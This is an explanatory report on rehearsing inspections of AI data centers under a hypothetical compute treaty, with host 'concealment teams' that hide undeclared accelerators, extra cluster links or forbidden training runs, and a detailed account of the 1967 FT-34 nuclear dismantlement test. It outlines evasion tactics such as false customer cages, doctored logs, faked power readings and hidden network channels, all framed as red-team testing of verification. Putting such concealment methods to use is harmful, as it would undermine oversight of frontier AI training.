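# Host concealment red teams in mock inspections of AI facilities

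## What a mock inspection with a cheating host is

A mock inspection is a rehearsal of an arms-control inspection. Some people play the inspectors, others play the host (the state or operator whose facility the inspectors visit), and both follow rules that a treaty might impose. Governments have rehearsed nuclear and chemical inspections this way for decades. AI inspections are now a candidate for rehearsal because several groups of researchers have proposed ways to check international limits on training the most powerful AI models, and some of these proposals would send foreign inspectors into the data centers where the training happens.

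In some mock inspections, the host cheats on purpose. The organizers give a team on the host's side something forbidden to hide, then record whether the inspectors find it. They also record what the inspectors learn that they shouldn't, since few hosts will agree to inspections if they cannot keep their secrets. These two aims conflict because access restrictions that protect a trade secret can hide a violation just as well, and an exercise with a cheating host is a way to find out how often that happens.

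### Chips, clusters, runs and declarations

An AI treaty would probably start by counting accelerators, the chips built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, a common model, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Treaty designers like hardware because it is physical. Large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

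A cluster is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work on one job. Cluster capacity, the amount of computation the group can do in a given time, depends on those links as well as the number of chips. Accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the model during training, so slow links leave chips idle.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Its size is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand H100 chips working at 40% of their rated speed would need about 58 days for a run of that size. According to the United Nations, the computation used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. On the same trend, a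 2026 run would be about sixteen times larger than one in 2024. Using a finished model to answer requests, or inference, happens on the same kinds of chips as training, which causes much of the trouble described below.

A declaration is the host's formal statement of what a facility contains and does, which inspectors compare with the facility itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues explained that verification tends to start from declarations because their number is limited and each makes a concrete claim that somebody can check. It is harder to check that nothing undeclared exists anywhere.

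### One imagined inspection

Suppose two states have agreed to license every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to declare their large data centers. The host declares a hall with 4,096 accelerators, all doing inference for paying customers. Six inspectors have two days. They may walk the hall with escorts, count the racks, and read serial numbers off fifty servers of their choice. They may not enter a customer's cage, photograph the cabling, or look at a live screen.

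The concealment team is the red team on the host's side, with orders to hide a violation within the rules of the exercise. A week before the inspectors arrive, it moves 512 undeclared accelerators into a cage, hangs a customer's nameplate on the door and leaves the cage off the equipment list. During the visit, the escorts apply the rule about customer cages politely and strictly. On the second afternoon, an inspector remarks on the warm air near one cage and asks to see inside. The escort lets her look through a gap in the cover from two meters away. She sees dark server fronts like hundreds of others in the hall, and the inspectors find the facility compliant.

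The control team, which umpires the exercise, knew from the start what the concealment team hid and holds a sealed note of it. Its members also enforce the rules on both sides and keep the record. They note that the inspectors missed a violation. Then they go through the inspectors' notebooks and find a sketch of the overhead cable trays, from which a competent engineer could work out how the host wires its cluster. The inspector drew it only to find her way back to the exit, but it still counts as a disclosure, meaning protected information that the inspectors could learn, whether or not they noticed it.

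A single visit like this provides only anecdotal evidence. If the organizers repeat it with other hiding places and include halls with no violation, without telling the inspectors which are which, they can measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the inspectors correctly identify. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a violation that they wrongly call violations. If the organizers then let the inspectors open customer cages, they raise access by one level, a defined step on a scale from little to full access, and can measure how much detection improves and how much more the host has to disclose.

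### Managed access and the secrets it protects

The rules about cages and cameras in the imagined hall are a form of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. Such limits include escorts, covers, restricted areas and restricted instruments.

The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site it suspects. The suspected state may not refuse, but it may manage the visit. It can clear papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers, have the inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it keeps out of view has nothing to do with the suspicion.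 People who borrow the idea tend to forget this duty. In the imagined hall, the inspector settled for a glance through a gap, and the host never had to offer better evidence.

Research on dismantling nuclear warheads took the idea further, because the object to be verified is itself secret. Inspectors want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the host cannot let them learn how the warhead works. British and Norwegian researchers began rehearsing such visits in the late 2000s. They worked on an instrument that measures radiation but has an information barrier, so it displays only a green or a red light.

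An AI operator has its own list of things to cover. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come first, since a thief who copies them has the product. The algorithms and code behind a training run may be worth nearly as much to a rival. Customers' data belongs to people who never agreed to any inspection. The list also includes the design of the cluster (how the operator wires and cools thousands of accelerators so that they work as one machine) and the site's security arrangements, which would interest anyone planning a break-in. Existing rulebooks offer limited help with such a list. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that commonly used security standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.

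The operator's worry is reasonable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as a worst case that the inspecting side is a hostile government working with its own companies to steal the weights, code and training data. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. To inspectors, a host protecting secrets looks much like one hiding something prohibited.

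Wasil and colleagues suggest a compromise for AI in which inspectors get enough access to establish that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see what the chips are doing. Whether any set of rules achieves both is an empirical question that they do not test.

### What a host might hide

The same authors name two violations that verification has to catch, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Finding a secret data center in a remote area depends mostly on satellites, customs records and spies. At a site that inspectors will walk through, it is more useful to divide concealment into hiding chips, hiding capacity and hiding runs, because the concealment team needs different tricks for each.

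Hiding chips means keeping undeclared accelerators on the premises, as in the cage with the false nameplate. The 512 chips there are a modest violation on their own. If they were H100s running at 40% of rated speed, they would need more than fifteen years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large run, so a treaty may have to watch fairly small data centers too.

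A host can also declare every chip truthfully but lie about what the chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart describe a rule under which, for example, 128 accelerators have fast links among themselves, but their connection to the outside is fast enough only for text and far too slow for the exchanges that training requires. A few undeclared cables could turn a hall of inference machines permitted under such a rule into a training cluster without changing the chip count.

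A forbidden run on declared chips is even harder to detect. The serial numbers and cables match, and the violation lies only in what the machines compute. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Proposals therefore give inspectors logs of chip activity, measurements of power use, or a full account of how the operator used its chip-hours, detailed enough to show that too few are left over for a violation. The concealment team can try to falsify any of these. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as an obvious way to evade a data-center inspection.

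### Why an honest host is not enough

If the organizers run twenty rehearsals and the host is honest in all of them, an inspection team that reports compliance every time without inspecting anything will always be right. The organizers cannot calculate the team's detection rate, because there was nothing to detect.

Rehearsals with an honest host are still useful because they show whether two days are enough, whether the covers stay on, what information leaks, and how often inspectors report cheating when there is none. Cankaya argues that an agreement will collapse quickly if the inspecting side treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach, and asks for tests to find the typical false positives and their causes, which only honest cases can provide.

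They cannot supply the probability of detection, on which deterrence depends. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for an adversary who wants to cheat without being exposed: cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would lose a state ten times what it hopes to gain, inspectors need to catch just over one violation in ten, but if it would lose only twice the gain, they must catch more than half. Nobody can tell whether a given set of access rules meets this threshold without watching people try to cheat under those rules.

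A cheating host also has a reason to exploit the inspection rules, which an honest host does not. An honest host shrouds a rack because it is secret, so a cheating host can work out which shrouds the inspectors will accept without argument and hide the violation under one of them. Real violators would also have time to prepare. Cankaya notes that an attacker can practice in secret on a replica of the verification equipment and attempt only what has already worked.

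Thinking through evasions at a desk is cheaper than staging a mock inspection, and Wasil and colleagues recommend it as future research. They suggest that researchers brainstorm how an adversary might hide a run or a data center, how verification might catch it, and how the adversary might then respond. This is a good way to collect ideas for the concealment team, but it can't test whether a tired inspector will insist on opening the cage on the second afternoon.

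### Where things stood in late 2026

The published proposals differ in how much they rely on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart rely on them most, with inspectors visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stay put. They argue that this could begin at once, and that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that does not yet work. Wasil and colleagues add permanent on-site inspectors and challenge inspections modeled on those for chemical weapons.

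Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put more weight on devices. Their six layers of verification are security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they call for pilot programs and red teaming. Harack and colleagues likewise doubt that schemes built around personnel can verify an agreement on their own, though they value them as a quick parallel check. Cankaya would eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, for confidentiality and scale, but still needs people to guard the building and examine random samples of the monitoring hardware. So even the designs that rely most on machines need someone on site under escort, and what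 that person can see depends on access rules that nobody has settled. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, drew on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 past treaties to propose continuous monitoring with on-site inspections as the backstop. They say access provisions still need to be worked out.

Practical work has started, mostly on instruments. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a smaller planning workshop of about 40 people on verifying AI treaties. In 2026, experimenters also began testing whether an operator can disguise training so that outside sensors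 don't detect it.

The nearest thing to an exercise with a cheating host is a plan by the company Lucid Computing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute, using two servers with sixteen H100s between them. The institute will write its own plan of attack, which Lucid will not see in advance, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes. The attackers will try to fake power readings and smuggle data over hidden network channels, among other things. This gives the project a real adversary, and a mock inspection could copy its separation between builder and attacker. But the attackers will be trying to defeat devices, with no human inspector involved. Lucid also concedes that its equipment cannot verify what happens on undeclared chips that lack it, such as the imagined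 host's 512.

As of late 2026, no full mock inspection of an AI facility with a concealment team has turned up in the public record, at least under the names "mock inspection," "trial inspection" or "verification exercise." A government may have held one in secret, or a laboratory may have held one under another name. For measured results on what inspectors miss when the host is trying to fool them, readers can turn to Field Test FT-34, a nuclear exercise that the United States ran in 1967 with real and fake weapons.

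## The 1967 field test that measured secrecy and deception together

Between 21 June and 20 October 1967, the United States rehearsed inspecting its own nuclear disarmament at four weapons plants. Military officers played the foreign inspectors. The plants showed them 72 objects presented as nuclear weapons awaiting destruction, of which 40 were real and 32 were fake. Specialists who knew which details were classified attended every inspection and noted each secret that came into view. The organizers could therefore measure both how well the inspectors detected fakes and how much secret information was exposed under the same access rules.

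The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), is the fullest account of this exercise, Field Test FT-34. The report was secret when it appeared.

### An offer to destroy weapons in front of the other side

FT-34 grew out of a proposal the American ambassador made at the United Nations in September 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union would each destroy a substantial number of nuclear weapons in a way the other could verify. The United States would move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union 40,000. Earlier American offers had covered only the uranium, and Soviet diplomats had objected that this was "not disarmament."

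US officials needed to know what Soviet inspectors would learn if the Soviet Union accepted. They gave the question to Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had run jointly since 1963 to test whether possible arms-control measures were technically feasible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes FT-34 as the program's culmination. The exercise produced more than a thousand pages of documents, according to Aftergood in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*. Aftergood (2014) noted that newly declassified records included three boxes of Cloud Gap field test reports from 1962 to 1969.

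Under the planners' original concept, the inspectors would look at the weapons from the outside, count them and perhaps weigh them, all without radiation instruments. They would then wait outside a fence while the host took the weapons apart, and examine the metal and rubble that came out. The planners suspected that this would not convince anybody, and that convincing the inspectors would mean revealing some secrets. FT-34 therefore tested both the original concept and greater access.

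### Weapons, plants and teams

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built America's nuclear weapons at the time, supplied real bombs and warheads of five types that it was about to retire. The organizers combined these with four types of fakes to make four identical batches of 18, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes.

No single American plant could destroy the weapons alone. Each batch started at Pantex in Texas, where the inspectors examined the weapons before plant staff dismantled them out of sight. Plutonium then went to Rocky Flats in Colorado, uranium to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and casings and other non-nuclear parts to Paducah, Kentucky. The inspectors followed the material from plant to plant, toured each site before and after the work, watched explosives burn, and took part in laboratory tests of the recovered uranium and plutonium.

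The 26 inspectors were all serving officers except one, who had retired. All had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and they received ten days of training. They formed two groups of 13, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four, so the organizers could test whether larger teams did better.

A separate staff of controllers escorted the inspectors, kept the true record of what each object was, and coordinated the deceptions, which plant employees carried out. The Commission's classification specialists contributed about 28 person-months of work, and the whole exercise took about 43 person-years.

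### Four levels of access and four kinds of fake

Access to the weapons had four levels. At A1, the lowest, a team could examine, measure and weigh the outside of a weapon, with heavy tape over its markings and access doors. At A2, the doors were open, and the team could look inside and run a Geiger counter over the surface to find where the radioactive material was. A3 added cameras, neutron counters that could indicate plutonium, and gamma spectrometers, which identify a radioactive material by the energy of its radiation. At A4, the team could also study X-ray plates of the weapon.

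Other stages of the inspection had their own steps. When casings and parts reached Paducah, for example, A1 teams saw metal ingots and closed boxes, while A4 teams could pick up and measure the parts. Each level generally included the access given at lower levels. An AI site would need different steps but could keep this rule.

The organizers graded the fakes so that more convincing ones would fail at later steps. Each contained some uranium or plutonium, so the instruments would detect something. The crudest was a practice bomb with a little plutonium in its nose. The organizers expected A2 teams to catch it, because the open door showed an almost bare interior and the Geiger counter would detect radioactivity in the wrong place. They expected the gamma spectrometer to expose an artillery shell with uranium inside at A3. A modified training version of a real bomb was supposed to fail only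 at A4, when X-rays showed the wrong parts inside.

The fourth fake was built from the warhead section of a Hawk, an Army missile with a conventional warhead. The organizers put a convincing mock nuclear warhead inside and expected it to pass at every level.

### Results at each level

The table below combines the main results. After the test, weapons experts scored how much the information from the weapons would be worth to a foreign state, and the value scores are averages of their judgments. A5 is complete access to the dismantling, which the experts scored but the field inspectors never had.

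| Access level | Classified items exposed | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called real | Real weapons called fake | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: exterior only | 34 | 3% | 85% | 15% | 8.6 |
| A2: open doors, Geiger counter | 41 | 40% | 90% | 10% | 18.1 |
| A3: cameras, other radiation instruments | 60 | 53% | 92% | 8% | 27.4 |
| A4: X-ray plates | 112 | 62% | 95% | 5% | 97.2 |
| A5: full access (no field test) | – | – | – | – | 445.2 |

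The false-alarm rates in the fifth column follow from the fourth by subtraction. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not state how many judgments each percentage was based on, but its separate figures for two-man and four-man teams all fit 40 judgments of real weapons and 32 of fakes at each level. Its synopsis gives 49% of all calls as correct at A1 and 81% at A4, while its table gives 48% and 80%. Both pairs fit 35 and 58 correct calls out of 72, rounded in the synopsis and truncated in the table. The agency also reports 478 correct calls out of 720, or 66%. The larger total would make sense if teams with high access also gave a verdict at each lower level.

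On these counts, the inspectors at A1 correctly identified one of the fakes (3%) and wrongly called six of the real weapons fake (15%). This looks worse than chance, though the numbers are too small to prove it. If the inspectors had picked seven items at random, they would have picked one fake or none about one time in ten. The agency thought many calls at this level were "mostly guesses."

At A1, which used the access rules of the planners' original concept, the teams were right 49% of the time overall. This was slightly worse than the 56% (40 out of 72) they would have scored by calling every object real without looking.

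Opening the doors and giving inspectors Geiger counters made the biggest difference, raising detection from 3% to 40%. False alarms fell from 15% to 10%, so the inspectors weren't just becoming more suspicious. The agency found a statistically significant difference in correct calls between A1 and A2, and little difference between A3 and A4. Even with X-rays, the teams missed 12 of 32 fakes and called two real weapons fake. Across all levels, the best team identified 17 of the 18 objects in its batch correctly, and the worst identified seven.

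Four-man teams were right 73% of the time and two-man teams 63%, but the agency considered team size unimportant compared with access.

### What the design decided in advance

The detection rates partly reflect the organizers' choices. Because they had built three of the four fakes to fail at set access levels, they predicted before the test that inspectors would catch none of the fakes at A1, 25% at A2, 50% at A3 and 75% at A4. The inspectors caught 3%, 40%, 53% and 62%. Detection rose with access largely because the organizers had built a fake that each new instrument could expose. If the host had used only the Hawk design, the prediction would have been zero at every level.

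At A2, the teams caught 13 fakes, five more than predicted, so they either noticed clues that the designers had overlooked or guessed well. At A4, they caught 20 of the 32 fakes, four fewer than predicted. Only eight of the 32 were Hawks, so the teams missed at least four fakes that the X-rays should have exposed. The agency found that heavy shielding hid some parts on the X-ray plates, and that the overlapping images of many components were confusing. Some inspectors also couldn't interpret unusual readings from the gamma spectrometers.

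The results also depended on the rule for judging objects, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed them even if inspectors had seen the same evidence. Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a plausible reason for calling it fake. This would tend to lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because inspectors who suspected a fake but had no good argument had to call it real. Some still called objects fake for reasons the agency sometimes thought questionable, especially when the weapon was real.

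The samples are also effectively smaller than 72 judgments per level, because those judgments came from only four passes by a team through a batch, and the exercise used only nine designs. At comparable access levels, the first group of inspectors averaged 26 minutes per object in its first batch and 16 in its second, because it had seen the shapes before. An inspector who accepted a fake once was likely to accept a second fake of the same design. Any calculation that treats the judgments as independent will therefore overstate the precision of the results.

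Another weakness was that the fakes stayed the same from batch to batch. A real concealment team would have studied how the inspectors caught a fake and built a better one before the next batch, but the host's side in this test could not.

The agency ran a partial check on whether better inspectors would have helped. After the fieldwork, five teams of three specialists from the Commission's laboratories reviewed a booklet of the data available on each design at each level. They made far fewer false accusations than the officers, calling no more than 4% of the real weapons fake at any level. But they caught only 8%, 23%, 23% and 58% of the fakes at levels A1 to A4, and all but the first of these rates were lower than the officers'. However, the specialists were working from other people's measurements and could not re-examine a weapon.

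The booklet also described what full access would reveal, and at that level every team identified every design correctly. A few specialists were only 99% sure that the weapons would explode with full force, because tiny errors in dimensions can spoil some designs.

### Where the secrets came from

Tours of the plants exposed 21 of the 34 classified items revealed at the lowest level, while looking at the weapons exposed only two. Special tools and fixtures revealed the dimensions of the components they fitted. Inspectors also worked out the dimensions of the weapons' nuclear cores by looking into empty shipping containers. The containers were not secret on their own, but they became revealing once someone could connect them with a weapon.

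Other leaks were just as easy to overlook. Inspectors could measure an antenna on the outside of one weapon and calculate the frequency of its radar. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had supposedly cleaned, and analysis revealed a secret. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that dust on an inspector's shoes could also reveal secrets without the escorts noticing.

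X-rays, by contrast, exposed many more items. Between A3 and A4, the number exposed by inspecting the weapons rose from six to 58, which accounts for the entire increase in the total from 60 to 112.

These totals count the same secret twice if it came out at two plants. Without the duplicates, inspectors with high access saw 60 different secrets and those with the lowest access saw 33. The lowest level of access therefore exposed more than half as many distinct secrets as high access did, while giving inspectors almost no ability to detect fakes.

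Analysts found 56% of the exposed items in the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs, whether or not the inspectors had recognized them as secret. The share was about 51% with low access and 61% with high access, a difference the agency attributed mainly to cameras. The specialists' independent record was worthwhile because a host that counted only what the inspectors recorded would have underestimated the exposure by almost half.

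A count also doesn't measure how much each secret matters, so the agency asked experts from various parts of the weapons field to score the information by its worth to a foreign state. The experts, who answered anonymously and in a personal capacity, scored it once for a country like the Soviet Union and once for a country without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden. The agency averaged the two scores.

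Considering only what each level added, the experts thought the X-rays would be worth more to the Soviet Union than the radiation readings at A3. They thought the reverse was true for a country without nuclear weapons, which would gain more from learning which nuclear materials a weapon used. Averaging across the two kinds of country hides this difference, so a host estimating how much an inspection would reveal first needs to consider who is inspecting.

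### Deception in the laboratory

A host could also cheat after the weapons were gone, by handing over less uranium than it claimed. FT-34 tested this in laboratories the host controlled. Inspectors either watched technicians analyze the samples or did most of the work themselves, on equipment the plant had prepared. In some analyses, the staff secretly substituted materials or rigged an instrument, usually to make the uranium look about 2% better than it was.

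Inspection teams carried out 504 operations on samples in these tests, and plant staff cheated on 187 of them. The inspectors detected seven deceptions, or just under 4%. Three were in the analysis of plutonium at Rocky Flats, where inspectors twice caught staff trying to substitute materials and once correctly estimated the impurities that staff had added. The other four were in an extra round of uranium tests at Oak Ridge. Inspectors detected three of these because a malfunctioning instrument gave readings that didn't match what they could see in their samples. They detected the fourth because a technician who didn't know about the deception told his supervisor, in front of them, that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before.

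So more than half of the detections depended on the host's mistakes, which the host then corrected. Its staff repaired the instrument and explained the exercise to the technicians more thoroughly. In the final week, three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge plant's own contractor took over as inspectors and detected none of the 12 deceptions they faced. This suggests that professional skill alone wasn't enough to catch the deceptions, but it doesn't prove that they had become undetectable. Inspectors with a 4% chance of catching each deception would miss all 12 about 61% of the time.

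The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency nevertheless described a 4% detection rate as "a substantial risk for the evader." *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), published by the London research group VERTIC, includes a calculation that helps explain why. If a host cheats 20 times with a 4% risk of detection each time, inspectors have about a 56% chance of catching at least one attempt.

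This holds only if the attempts are independent, and in FT-34 they were not, since three of the seven detections came from a single fault. Cheating methods tend to either work repeatedly or fail repeatedly, so the chance of getting through 20 attempts unnoticed is probably higher than calculated. Under Cankaya's deterrence rule, a 4% risk of detection on a single attempt deters only a host that would lose more than 25 times what it hopes to gain.

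Another problem is that the agency's summary volume doesn't report how many of the 317 honest laboratory operations the inspectors wrongly challenged. Without that number, the 4% detection rate could reflect either slight insight or chance.

Inspectors could not rely on weight records to catch what they missed. They tried to match the weight of each batch to the total weight of everything that came out of it, but plant staff did the weighing on unreliable scales, and the inspectors only spot-checked it. Plants used different methods, and inspectors made mistakes when converting kilograms to pounds. One team's figures were off by 800 pounds. That was only about 3% of a batch's average weight, but it equaled about 93% of all the uranium and plutonium recovered from a batch, so the error could have hidden the loss of nearly all the material the treaty covered.

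After the test, specialists agreed that a host in control of the laboratory could probably exaggerate the content of uranium-235, the part that matters for weapons, by up to about 5%. A larger exaggeration would probably alert skilled analysts. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control over the laboratory. This is one of the few recommendations in the report that would, in principle, reveal no weapon design secrets, provided the host blends the material first.

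### The price of each step

To help a government choose an access level, the agency plotted accuracy against the value of the revealed information. It measured accuracy by averaging the scores of the field inspectors and the laboratory specialists, which gave 53% correct calls at A1, 67% at A2, 71% at A3 and 80% at A4. The A5 figure was 100%, based on the specialists' perfect result.

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the increase in the value score gives a rough price for each step:

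| Step | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Increase in value score | Points gained per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 14 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| A2 to A3 | 4 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| A3 to A4 | 9 | 69.8 | 0.13 |
| A4 to A5 | 20 | 348.0 | 0.06 |

By this measure, opening the doors and allowing a Geiger counter was about 25 times better than going from X-rays to full access, so a host that had to give something up would start with the doors and the Geiger counter.

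The graph is less reliable at both ends. On the left, the score of 53% is lower than the 56% that calling everything real would earn. On the right, nobody tested full access in the field, and the agency acknowledged that a few experts had raised the average by giving extremely high scores to complete weapon designs. The value scores also leave out secrets revealed by the buildings rather than the weapons.

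In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written a month after the fieldwork, staff warned that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive" design information, particularly about some of the thermonuclear weapons. However, the experts who scored the information thought the location of radioactive material was worth less to a foreign state than a close look at the outside of the weapons. They apparently assumed that foreign observers already knew roughly where the material was.

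The Commission's staff and the experts could both be right, because the staff judged how secret the information was and the experts judged how useful it would be. The agency's graph uses the experts' judgments. By the staff's judgments, A2 is not a good trade-off.

Cliff and colleagues complained in 2010 that no exercise had tried to find the best balance between the information inspectors demand and what the host is willing to supply. The agency's graph showed a government both quantities on one page, but it did not identify the best balance either.

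### A building made for inspection

Most of the disclosure at low access was avoidable. The plants did not try to hide secrets connected with the test weapons, because the organizers wanted to know what inspectors would see in an ordinary plant. They did keep unrelated production work behind curtains and partitions. The totals in the first table therefore reflect an unprepared host and overstate what a careful one would reveal.

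The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated how much preparation would help by imagining a single purpose-built building with universal tools that revealed nothing about any particular weapon. Staff would mask revealing features on the weapons, crush or melt the non-nuclear parts before anyone saw them, and mix the ashes after burning the explosives. They would also blend uranium from different weapons and clean the work areas to remove any telltale dust.

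Under these conditions, the agency expected exposed items to fall from 34 to one at A1, from 41 to three at A2, and from 60 to five at A3. At A4 they would fall only from 112 to 59, because 58 of the remaining 59 would come from inspecting the weapons themselves. Preparation works well against accidental leaks but can't do much about instruments designed to look inside an object.

These are desk estimates, and nobody repeated the exercise to check them. If they are roughly right, the middle levels become much more attractive. Going from A1 to A3 in such a building would expose four more classified items and might raise the detection rate from 3% to about 53%. The Commission's warning still applies, because those few items could be among the most sensitive. Masking a weapon might also hide some of the clues that inspectors had used to identify fakes, so the 1967 detection rates may not apply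 in such a building.

Both agencies wanted the special building, but they were pessimistic about what inspectors could establish there. According to the final report, a government that wanted near certainty would have to grant complete access to the weapons and the entire process of destroying them. A government that would accept less certainty should restrict inspectors to the outside of the weapons, much as in the original concept. The agency admitted that the inspectors' conviction would then be "very low." It also doubted that even this restriction would protect everything of use to a foreign government, since the experts had put some value on unclassified details visible from the outside.

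At the recommended level, inspectors had caught one fake in 32, which was acceptable given what the treaty was supposed to achieve. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the government had decided that it did not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium left military use. The inspections at Pantex could therefore be weak if those in the laboratory were strong, which is why control of the laboratory was so important. The same results would be alarming under a treaty that limited the number of weapons.

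The Commission's staff used this argument to question the whole exercise. They had doubted beforehand that FT-34 would produce surprises, and the fieldwork did not change their minds. They noted that X-rays had revealed a great deal without assuring anyone that the weapons were real. In their view, only exploding the weapons could give positive assurance, and they did not consider that sensible.

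The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drew nearly the opposite lesson. It recommended that Americans run another thorough field test before any foreign inspectors arrived, using the actual building, the procedures planned for the treaty and the specific types of weapons to be destroyed. It wanted more practice inspections for the inspectors and separate training for the controllers, whose questions about the fakes in 1967 could not be answered in joint sessions because the inspectors were present. It also wanted controllers on site one or two weeks early, since those at Pantex had only three days to prepare. It wrote that FT-34 had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated." The case of the technician who mentioned the altered instrument supports the agency's position well, because a desk study would not have included him.

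## Setting up the exercise: violations, teams and rules

The 1967 exercise FT-34 is unusual because its organizers planted fakes. In the nuclear disarmament exercises that Western governments have written up since 2008, the host had secrets to protect but, as far as the published accounts show, no orders to cheat. An organizer planning a mock inspection of an AI facility can borrow the planted violation from FT-34 and learn from the later accounts how hosts, inspectors and umpires behave and what goes wrong with teams and rules. No public rulebook for combining the two kinds of exercise has turned up, so the organizer has to infer one.

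### A violation large enough to matter

A host could hide one accelerator in a desk drawer, and inspectors who missed it would have missed nothing important. The concealed quantity has to be large enough to defeat the purpose of the treaty. The imagined treaty licenses every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 at 40% of its rated speed sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size needs

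10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for a single chip. The host can divide this work among many chips for a short time or fewer chips for a long time:

| Length of the hidden run | Chips needed (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 |
| 1 year | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 4,000 |

The smallest hidden cluster that matters therefore depends on the time between inspections. If inspectors come once a year, a host with 8,000 undeclared chips can start the day after one inspection and finish at about the time of the next, though it still has to get the chips in and out unseen. If they come every 90 days, the host needs 32,000 chips to finish between visits. With 8,000, it would have to keep them hidden through at least three visits. If each visit independently had a 30% chance of finding the chips, the host would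 get through three visits about a third of the time. As with the laboratory deceptions in FT-34, its real chances are probably better.

An organizer should redo the calculation for the chips and the threshold that the treaty covers. If the chips' sustained speed is twice as high, every number in the table halves. Slow links between hidden chips raise the numbers because the chips sit idle for longer.

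The host can also split a run across buildings. If it can join sites of 5,000 chips each, as Scher and Thiergart warn, two sites are enough for a year-long run and seven for a 90-day run. An exercise with only the 512 chips behind the false nameplate therefore tests one piece of a violation, and its organizers should describe it that way, because a host that splits a run has to get every piece past the inspectors.

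The useful measure of a forbidden run on declared chips is the share of the site's computing time that the host diverts. At a site with 100,000 declared H100s, the run would take about 32% of the chips for 90 days or 8% for a year. The smaller share is presumably easier to pass off as maintenance or idle time. For hidden capacity, the organizer can count the chips that the undeclared cables join into one cluster and look that number up in the table.

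Few organizers will be able to borrow 8,000 accelerators, enough to fill 1,000 servers at eight per server. Nuclear exercises face the same problem and use substitutes. British and Norwegian planners used radioactive cobalt in place of a bomb's plutonium, and a Franco-German exercise in 2022 used a weak source that mimicked about 50 grams of plutonium. Retired servers or empty cases could stand in for accelerators, provided they have every property the inspectors are allowed to check. If the inspectors may measure electricity or heat, the substitutes have to consume power.

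Inspectors should know what size of violation matters under the treaty, even though they don't know whether anyone has hidden one. In the 2022 exercise, nobody had told them the size or shape of the nuclear component. They didn't know whether it could fit through an air hose, so they spent hours putting seals on anything that looked like a way out. The evaluators thought a short briefing would have saved much of that time. Inspectors at a data center who know they are looking for hundreds of servers don't need to search desk drawers.

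### Honest hosts and three different verdicts

Britain and Norway held three visits between 2008 and 2010. They invented two states for the exercise, Torland and Luvania. Torland had nuclear weapons and had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs. It had invited Luvania, which had none, to verify the dismantling of one of them. In the first two visits, in December 2008 and June 2009, Norwegians played the hosts at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and the British played the inspectors. The planners told both teams that the process was collaborative. The hosts had orders to show that Torland was complying with the treaty while protecting its secrets.

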